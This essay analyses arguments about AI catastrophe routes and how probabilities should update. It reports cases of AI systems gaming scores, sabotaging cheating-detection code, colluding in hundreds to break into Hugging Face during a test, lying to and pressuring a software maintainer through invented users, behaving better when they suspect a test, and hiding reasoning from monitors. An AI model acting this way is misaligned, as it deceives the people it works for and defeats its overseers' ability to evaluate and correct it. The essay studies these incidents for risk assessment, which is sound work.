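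Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 95 per cent likely with a jump and 35 per cent likely without one. If they give a jump a 20 per cent chance, their overall estimate of catastrophe is 47 per cent. For that estimate to reach 90 per cent, they would have to be about 92 per cent sure of a jump.

This disagreement also affects what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which is easier to justify if nothing else can work. MacAskill prefers many measures that each help a little, including slowing down an intelligence explosion, and Shlegeris also finds gradual measures more promising.

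### What would settle it

Measurements of how smoothly AI improves can show whether a jump has happened, but not whether safety methods survive gradual change. To test this, researchers could choose a set of methods that work on one generation of models, predict how many will still work on the next, and then try them unchanged. Of 30 methods, 10 would fail if a third failed at each step, as in Yudkowsky's example, and one or two would fail if the rate were only 5 per cent.

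It also matters whether researchers could have seen the failures coming. Shlegeris thought most of the surprises so far could have been found earlier in weaker systems. He mentioned two surprising discoveries: that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, and that a model can pick up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. He said he would start to expect more surprises at each further step if every tenfold increase in effective computing power brought something equally strange that researchers could not find in weaker models, even when they went back to look.

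Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered is irrelevant if they did not discover it in time. The test should therefore record both what weaker models could have revealed and what people learned from them in time. If weaker models showed the warning signs, but researchers missed them or companies went ahead anyway, that would support a high risk from human failure without a jump. If no weaker model showed the warning signs, the case for a hidden threshold would be much stronger. If fixed methods kept working across several large increases in capability, including in models that could no longer distinguish tests from real opportunities, near-certainty would be very hard to defend.

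## What each route predicts, and what has been observed

Each route leads us to expect different things before any catastrophe, so recent events can favour one route over another.

| Route | What to expect before a catastrophe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden route | AI does more of the work of improving AI, each gain comes sooner than the last, and one developer pulls away from its rivals | AI does most of the research but progress doesn't speed up, or rivals keep catching up within months |
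| Proxy route | More capable systems find more ways to score well without doing what people want, and old repairs stop working | This kind of cheating becomes rarer as systems improve, even where they can't tell a test from real use |
| Disempowerment route | As AI takes over work, most people's share of income falls, and their votes, strikes and protests achieve less | AI takes over much of the work, but people keep their incomes and can still overrule or replace the systems |

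Some evidence fits more than one row. For example, an AI system that can do a researcher's job could both speed up AI research and put the researcher out of work.

### Progress in public models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025), it found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This is a change in the trend's slope rather than a sudden jump above the trend, although a sharp enough change in slope can also count as a discontinuity.

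The leading companies have stayed close together, at least in the models they sell. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra for first place, and a Google model had matched Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

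They also found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, a six-month lead was enough to win. The same lead would matter little if takeoff lasted ten years. The gap therefore supports the sudden route only if progress becomes much faster than it is now.

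Some skills have improved more abruptly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt, of the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, called that result a real leap for leading models.

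It could be a discontinuity, but the score can't show how large. A model slightly better than the test requires and one vastly better would both score about 99.9 per cent. Win rates are also misleading, because a steady gain in skill can take a player from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game quite quickly. The public record up to late 2026 shows very fast progress and a few possible jumps, with no developer far in front.

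### How much of the research AI can do

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and the researcher Tom Houlden tried to estimate how fast AI would progress once it could do all the work of improving AI software. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

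If AI progress ran at three times its normal speed, a company's six-month lead over its rival would equal eighteen months of ordinary progress. At ten times, it would equal five years. Only the tenfold case looks much like the older sudden route, and Davidson and Houlden thought it fairly unlikely. Both figures assume that AI has already taken over the research.

Much of what the companies have disclosed about AI's effect on their own work is testimony. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that AI was starting to cause large changes at Anthropic, which he co-founded. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Both men have an interest in AI seeming impressive, and "intern" suggests someone who still needs supervision.

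Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which includes research. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes its first attempt, in which a researcher gave the best available AI agents three tasks from his own job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three. In a larger test in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff.

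The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying. But Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

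*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

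These results are evidence that an explosion hasn't begun with public models, but they don't show that one is far away. The best average rose by 17 points in about a month, if the grading stayed the same. AI companies' own research may also suit the models better than Epoch's does, because more of it is writing code and running experiments with a clear score.

The remaining weaknesses could still slow research down. If AI made four-fifths of research work instant and people did the other fifth at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast, however good AI became at its part. Going faster would require AI to take over some of the judgement too.

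### The gap between public and private models

Companies decide which models the public sees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

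A gap like this can grow while public progress looks smooth. Suppose a company's private and public models start out equal, but the private ones double in ability every three months and the public ones every six. After a year, the private models have improved sixteenfold and the public ones fourfold, but someone who watched only the public models would see a steady trend.

If companies can hold models back, the public record is weaker evidence against a jump. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that a company has made a jump. If companies released every model immediately, the record might have a 10 per cent chance of looking smooth after a jump and a 90 per cent chance without one. A smooth record should then lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. If holding models back gives the record a 70 per cent chance of looking smooth even after a jump, the estimate should fall only to about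 16 per cent.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some results support them. She reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a third case, in which a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by the third day. Mathematics may exaggerate the lead of unreleased models over released ones, however, because computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train models to write them. According to Mills, the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

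Her account also has both companies in much the same position, which counts against a single runaway leader. Poor security counts against one too. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them. A leader whose methods are this easy to steal would struggle to stay ahead, although a theft could give the thief's project a sudden boost.

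In 2025, Collier objected to the sudden route because AI had improved fairly predictably. That was a good reason for doubt then, but it is weaker now that AI does some of the research that improves AI and the most capable systems are out of public view. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, but he still found an intelligence explosion credible in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The sudden route has regained some support, mainly for a version in which several companies speed up together and much less for one in which a single system leaves everyone else behind.

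### Systems that game their scores

The evidence for the mechanism behind the proxy route is stronger. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the code that scored it. On a larger set of software tasks, where it generally could not see that code, it cheated in about 0.7 per cent of runs. This supports Christiano's account of systems that exploit a measure when they can, but also suggests that people can reduce the problem by hiding the measure.

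Learning to cheat on coding tasks can, but need not, lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere. When they asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Much of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

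The experiment connects the two parts of *What failure looks like*. Training on a poor measure (Part I) produced a system that worked against its overseers, which is a step towards Part II. But the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, and they found a remedy that took little effort.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

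The agents were seeking information about a score, not power for its own sake, so the incident is closer to Part I. Their cooperation is relevant to Part II, though, because Ngo had doubted that many AI systems would revolt together, and here hundreds joined an attack that nobody had told them to carry out. They were taking a test for the same company and had similar incentives, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether systems with different developers and owners would cooperate. OpenAI has since built a new test based on it.

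In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 posted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It lied to the project's maintainer and invented other users to put social pressure on the maintainer. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano used the case to illustrate systems gaming their grading, because the model treated the maintainer as an obstacle.

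The institute replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. The original test had the cyber safeguards switched off, and the institute says no harm resulted.

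The newer models may behave better because they have better goals, or because they are better at recognising tests. Suppose an older model attacks in 40 per cent of runs and never suspects a test, while a newer one attacks in 10 per cent but suspects a test in 60 per cent. If the newer model never attacks when it suspects a test, all its attacks occur in the other 40 per cent of runs, and it attacks in 25 per cent of those. It has improved on the older model, but by much less than the fall from 40 to 10 per cent suggests.

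Christiano thinks this is already a problem. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If they are right, a declining rate of bad behaviour in tests is no longer good evidence of alignment by itself.

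### Can AI help repair AI?

MacAskill's plan for gradual progress was to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Two studies from August 2026 suggest this may work better for some problems than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

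In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to the 50 per cent they would get by guessing, and one scored lower.

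With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would often score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the test can't show that the newer models are worse than the older ones. It does suggest that they are no closer to human judgement, even though models were improving quickly at mathematics and coding over the same period.

Christiano predicted a difference of this kind in 2019, contrasting goals that are easy to measure with goals that people have to understand. AI research agents are strong when they can use a score to check whether a repair has worked, but weaker at deciding which repairs are worth attempting. Nobody can tell within a day whether a research programme was a good idea. Epoch's results had the same pattern.

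The pattern is encouraging if early failures will be obvious and measurable, but less so for failures that look like success, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked on faults that people had already identified. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, a researcher who co-founded a new safety organisation, expects a "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good. Afterwards, models will increasingly decide what feedback their successors get. A mistake in one generation could then affect the next without anyone noticing, which would make both the proxy route and the sudden route more likely.

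### A three-year warning from the author of the slow story

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue goals and run the world as people do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development down.

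A week later, according to Constantin, he put the chance of a takeover within the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed. He said that many recent mathematical results and a finding by METR about Anthropic had changed his view.

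A constant risk of 10 per cent a year adds up to about 27 per cent over three years. A 50 per cent risk over three years implies a higher annual risk, either because the danger grows or because development is faster than he assumed for the 10 per cent figure. Wells quotes him saying that much of the risk is further in the future, so he probably expects the danger to grow.

The warning is hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier forecast of a slow takeoff. He expected world output to double over four years before any takeover. For a takeover by late 2029 to fit that forecast, the doubling would already have to be under way, and world output is growing far too slowly for that. On timing, he now sounds closer to Yudkowsky, who expected modest growth until the takeover.

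In his Toronto lectures, however, he still blamed training that rewards high scores instead of real help, and he has not adopted Yudkowsky's explanation. He also described a powerful AI recruiting human allies and creating confusion, so that the public couldn't tell whether AI, a government or a technology company was responsible for a crisis. This resembles the chaotic ending of Part II, but it would come before AI had taken over most of the economy. His forecast therefore combines the proxy route's mechanism with nearly the speed of the sudden route.

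Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His position and record make the warning worth taking seriously, but it is one person's judgement. It also shouldn't count as separate evidence from the mathematical results that prompted it.

### What people ask chatbots to decide

Direct evidence for the disempowerment route is harder to find, because the route concerns whole institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied individual conversations, looking for ones in which a chatbot might lead someone to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values.

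One study used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. On a sample that people also rated, over 95 per cent of the classifications were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about government surveillance. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

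They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent messages written by the chatbot and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. The rates seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

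These figures give limited support to Kulveit and colleagues. Severe cases were rare, and someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still vote and earn a salary. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace people entirely. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI suggests, society's work could stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it.

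The study also provides evidence for the proxy route, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its chatbot to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. But some users may like deferring to someone, and their approval doesn't show that the advice harmed them.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this could develop over time. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser's suggestions. After each round,

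new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the person starts out fully independent, they follow the adviser about 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 77 per cent after twenty.

An adviser that optimizes for approval has to choose between giving the best answer now and making the person more dependent, which will bring more approval later. Building dependence gains more approval overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy includes building dependence when sessions last sixteen rounds, but not when they last fifteen. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, although it can't undo the effects of earlier advice.

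This is a mathematical result about a simplified model of a person, not an observation. Companies could test its prediction that the same training would make users more dependent on assistants that remember them for months than on assistants that forget them after each conversation. The result also shows how a badly chosen measure could cause disempowerment, so the two routes may be less separate in practice than in theory.

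### Work

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as the economy stops needing them. By late 2026, the overall American figures showed little sign of this. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed by companies to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

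That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend. Neither number fully measures AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoff figures don't show when a firm has stopped hiring junior staff. Goldman did see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

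Call centres provide a clearer example. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

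Even here the evidence is mixed. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that call centres and related firms in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. A worker who moves from a call centre to a worse-paid office job is worse off, but there is still demand for their labour.

AI's limited ability to do whole jobs may explain why the effects are so small. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average, according to UNU's *Beyond the hype*. In late 2025, the best agent completed six of them (2.5 per cent) to a professional standard. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the figure was still below 5 per cent in mid-2026. More capable models have appeared since. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest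 Claude models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he says they are still uneven and excludes most whole jobs from that description.

The employment figures are therefore evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but they hardly test Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which concerns what happens after AI can do most work more cheaply than people. A stronger test would be whether people kept their income and political influence after AI had largely taken over their occupations.

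### Votes against data centres

Jedlička predicted that people would resist well before AI made them powerless, and there was a clear case in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in ten American states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Linford's *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* (2026) gives a slightly different count of about 38 limits passed out of 44. In Perry, Ohio, 87 per cent voted to make subsidised data centres post bonds.

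The opposition had also reached state politics. Before the election, Linford's *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (2026) counted nine candidates for governor who wanted to pause the construction of new data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 13 states would get 70 per cent of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028, and ten of those states were electing governors. Technology shares fell sharply in the days after the vote, which Linford attributes to the results, though there may have been other causes.

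Ordinary people organised against a rich industry and won, which is evidence against a smooth and unopposed loss of human influence. According to Capital B, opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They were not protecting their jobs or resisting AI in general, so people may slow AI down for reasons that have little to do with existential risk.

The votes also fit part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Residents had influence because the companies needed land, water, electricity and permission to build from them. Companies can move to places with fewer objections, and they don't need a new building permit for software that is already running. The evidence against the disempowerment route would be stronger if voters could still force a government or company to change or replace an AI system that it had come to depend on.

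## How the total probability should move when one route weakens

Suppose someone thinks AI could cause a catastrophe either through a sudden jump or gradually, and then becomes convinced that the sudden route is closed. Their total probability of catastrophe should almost always fall, by an amount that depends on how the two routes are connected and exactly what the person learned. The numbers in the examples were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the real risk.

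### Sharing out what is left

Start with three outcomes that exclude one another: a 30 per cent chance of a sudden catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance of a gradual one and a 60 per cent chance of neither. The total risk is 40 per cent. Ruling out the sudden catastrophe leaves outcomes worth 70 percentage points, and dividing each by 0.70 makes them add up to 100 per cent again:

P(gradual catastrophe) = 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14.

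The gradual route has become more likely, but the total has fallen from 40 to 14 per cent because most of the probability taken from the weakened route goes to no catastrophe. A defender can rightly say that the gradual route now deserves more attention, and a critic can rightly say that the overall case is much weaker.

If the total was T and the excluded route had probability a, the new total is (T − a) / (1 − a), which is lower than T unless T was 100 per cent. Someone who keeps the total at 40 per cent after excluding a route with a probability of 30 per cent has raised the gradual route from 10 to 40 per cent without learning anything that would justify this.

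Others lower the probability of the route they have read about and leave the other probabilities unchanged. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) describes earlier experiments by Van Wallendael and Hastie in which participants tended to revise only the hypothesis they had received information about, so their probabilities no longer added up to 100 per cent. In the example, this would leave the gradual route at 10 per cent and safety at 60 per cent, with 30 per cent unassigned.

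"Ruling out" a route should mean giving it a very low probability rather than zero. If someone puts the sudden route at 0.1 per cent, evidence that is 100 times as likely when the route is real as when it isn't raises that to about 9 per cent. If they put it at zero, no amount of such evidence can raise it. This matters because the sudden route regained some support in 2026.

### The letter in the desk

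*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) tested whether people can make this kind of update, using a problem about a lost letter. An assistant puts your letters in your desk 80 per cent of the time and somewhere else the other 20 per cent. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely to hold the letter. You search them one by one and have found nothing so far. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely that it is in the next drawer?

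The easiest way to solve this is to imagine two more drawers, both locked, that stand for everywhere else the letter could be. Each of the ten drawers then has a 10 per cent chance of holding it. After n empty drawers, 10 − n remain, and you can open 8 − n of them, so

P(letter in the desk) = (8 − n) / (10 − n)

P(letter in the next drawer) = 1 / (10 − n).

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* reaches the same answer using odds. The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4 to 1. The four opened drawers are certain to be empty if the letter is elsewhere, but only 50 per cent likely to be empty if it is in the desk, so finding them empty lowers the odds to 2 to 1.

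| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Only 12 of the 61 students in the main experiment saw that the probability for the whole desk falls while the probability for the next drawer rises, and none of them got the numbers right. In about two-thirds of their answers, students kept one of the starting figures fixed. Some kept the whole desk at 80 per cent, and one wrote that the probability "is 80%, and that's it!" That would give the last drawer an 80 per cent chance after seven empty ones. Others kept each drawer at 10 per cent, so the chance for the desk fell to 70 per cent after one empty drawer and to 10 per cent after seven.

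Both errors have counterparts in arguments about AI. Someone who keeps the total risk fixed as routes drop out makes the first error and ends up giving the last route, like the last drawer, the probability that all the routes once shared. Someone who leaves the probability of each remaining route unchanged makes the second error and lowers the total too far.

Falk and colleagues suspect that many students thought of the 80 per cent as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of what they knew. Drawing the two locked drawers helped. In one follow-up, 18 of 54 people solved the problem, and in another, 48 of 109 correctly gave the chance for the desk and 73 correctly gave the chance for the next drawer. But none of them could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus. Discussions of AI risk usually omit their own version of the locked drawers, because they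 name the ways to fail and leave survival as an unlabelled remainder.

Falk and colleagues also discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. A thief smashes the first five and Holmes the last. Holmes's confidence never falls because he started out certain. If he had started at 50 per cent, the last bust would have had only a 14 per cent chance of containing the pearl. Someone who is certain of catastrophe can likewise rule out one route after another without lowering their total probability. Their updating is consistent, so critics have to challenge the original certainty.

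### Learning that there will be no jump

Evidence against the sudden route often concerns one of its premises, such as whether there will be a jump in capability at all. A jump need not end badly, and its absence doesn't guarantee safety. The total is therefore

P(jump) × P(catastrophe given a jump) + P(no jump) × P(catastrophe given no jump).

Suppose a jump has a 50 per cent chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent with a jump and 20 per cent without one. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40 per cent. If evidence lowers the chance of a jump to 10 per cent, the total risk becomes 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24 per cent.

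The total falls by the drop in the chance of a jump multiplied by the difference between the risk with a jump and the risk without one. Here that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. The total stays the same only if the two risks are equal. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so they could reasonably change their total very little if a jump became less likely. If they put the risk at 95 per cent with a jump and 90 per cent without one, the same evidence would lower their total by only 2 points, but they would need an independent argument for the 90 per cent.

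If someone in the main example still puts the total risk at 40 per cent after the chance of a jump has fallen to 10 per cent, they must now believe that the risk without a jump is about 38 per cent, nearly twice the earlier figure. They may have good reasons for the increase, but those reasons have to concern gradual progress, because a lower chance of a jump is not itself evidence that gradual progress is more dangerous.

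These figures produce the same three outcomes as before, with the 60 per cent chance of safety divided in two:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 30% | 20% |
| No jump | 10% | 40% |

The table shows that the remaining risk depends on why the sudden route fails. If we learn that no jump will happen, only the bottom row remains, and the risk is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. If we learn that a jump would be harmless, perhaps because someone has found a reliable way to contain the system, a jump remains as likely as before and the risk falls to 10 per cent. The earlier answer of 14 per cent is right if we learn only that no sudden catastrophe will happen. It lies between the other two because either explanation could be correct.

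Arguments that AI progress will be smooth are mostly evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, so they should lower the total probability of existential catastrophe less than a method for containing AI would.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

The update from a 50 to a 10 per cent chance of a jump follows a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that ordinary Bayesian updating applies when someone learns that a claim is true, and that Jeffrey extended it to cases in which a claim only becomes more or less probable. Here, the rule changes the probability of a jump but keeps the risk with a jump and the risk without one fixed. A fall from 50 to 10 per cent requires evidence that is nine times as likely without a jump as with one.

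The rule also works for mutually exclusive outcomes. If the sudden catastrophe falls from 30 to 10 per cent instead of to zero, the other two outcomes share the remaining 90 per cent in their old ratio of one to six. The gradual route rises to about 13 per cent, and the total probability of catastrophe falls from 40 to about 23 per cent.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if the evidence changes the risk solely by changing the probability of the premise. That condition can easily fail here. Suppose AI improves smoothly for several years while companies have many small accidents and fix their causes. Observers would learn that a jump is less likely, and also that people are good at repairing AI systems. If the risk without a jump therefore falls from 20 to 15 per cent, the total falls to 19.5 per cent instead of 24. If AI improved just as smoothly but the companies ignored the accidents, the risk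 without a jump might rise to 30 per cent, which would make the total 33 per cent.

The same rule applies when a route becomes more likely. If new evidence raised the chance of a jump from 10 back to 30 per cent, the total would rise from 24 to 32 per cent. Anyone who lowered their estimate when progress looked smooth should be willing to raise it if progress stops looking smooth.

### Routes with a shared premise

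Two routes can depend on the same premise, so that the failure of one is evidence against the other. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, the sudden route has a 50 per cent chance and the proxy route a 30 per cent chance, independently of each other. If it is easy, neither can happen. At the start, the sudden route has a probability of 25 per cent and the proxy route 15 per cent. The chance of at least one is

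0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.325.

If we then learn that the sudden route will not happen, this is more likely to be true if alignment is easy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that alignment is hard falls from a half to a third:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The probability of the proxy route falls along with that of the weakened route, from 15 to 10 per cent, although nobody has studied the proxy route itself. The total probability falls from 32.5 to 10 per cent.

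The next table compares this with two other cases in which the routes start with the same probabilities, 25 and 15 per cent.

| Relation between the routes | Second route, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 15%, then 20% | 40%, then 20% |
| They are independent | 15%, then 15% | 36%, then 15% |
| They share a premise | 15%, then 10% | 32.5%, then 10% |

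The two separate probabilities are therefore not enough to predict how a person will update. The person also needs to say how likely the second route would be if the first failed, which Ngo asked Dai to consider for each of his arguments.

A route can also appear to become more likely because of how people classify catastrophes. Suppose the two routes are independent, but a sudden catastrophe would always come first and leave no time for a gradual one. Someone who records only the catastrophe that happens gives the gradual route 11 per cent at first and 15 per cent once the sudden route is gone. That figure rises only because a sudden catastrophe can no longer come first, not because the gradual route has become more dangerous. The total probability still falls from 36 to 15 per cent.

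When the routes share a premise, it matters even more why the first one failed. Suppose that the sudden route's 50 per cent chance is the chance of a jump, so that a jump is catastrophic whenever alignment is hard. If we then learn that there will be no jump, we learn nothing about alignment, and the proxy route stays at 15 per cent. If we learn that alignment is easy, that rules out both routes. If we learn only that the sudden route has failed, the proxy route falls to the 10 per cent calculated above.

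Much of the debate since 2018 has been about how likely a jump is. A lower estimate of that chance is not in itself a reason to think the proxy route less likely. Success at aligning AI systems would make the proxy route less likely, but would do less to reduce the chance of the disempowerment route. Evidence that societies respond quickly and competently to early warnings could lower the estimates for all three routes.

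### Trust in the people making the argument

Readers who can't check technical arguments have to rely partly on trust in the people who make them. That trust is a premise shared by the arguments for different routes, so if those people turn out to be wrong about one route, readers have a reason to doubt what they say about the others.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a group of researchers has good judgement about AI. The reader gives the gradual route the group describes a 20 per cent chance if the group's judgement is good and 5 per cent if it is poor, which works out to 14 per cent overall. The group also predicts a sudden jump by a certain date, and the jump doesn't happen. If people with good judgement would make such a mistake 30 per cent of the time and people with poor judgement 80 per cent of the time, the reader's trust in the group should fall from 60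 to 36 per cent, and their estimate for the gradual route should fall from 14 to about 10 per cent.

This is a reasonable response if the same people made both predictions, but the main defenders of the gradual routes often disagreed with those who expected a jump. Smooth progress should increase a reader's trust in Christiano, who argued in 2018 that it was likely. If smooth progress were 80 per cent likely given that his judgement is good and 30 per cent likely given that it is poor, seeing it would raise trust in him from 60 to 80 per cent and the estimate for his route from 14 to 17 per cent. These figures probably overstate the increase, because he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three and so took only a modest risk of being wrong.

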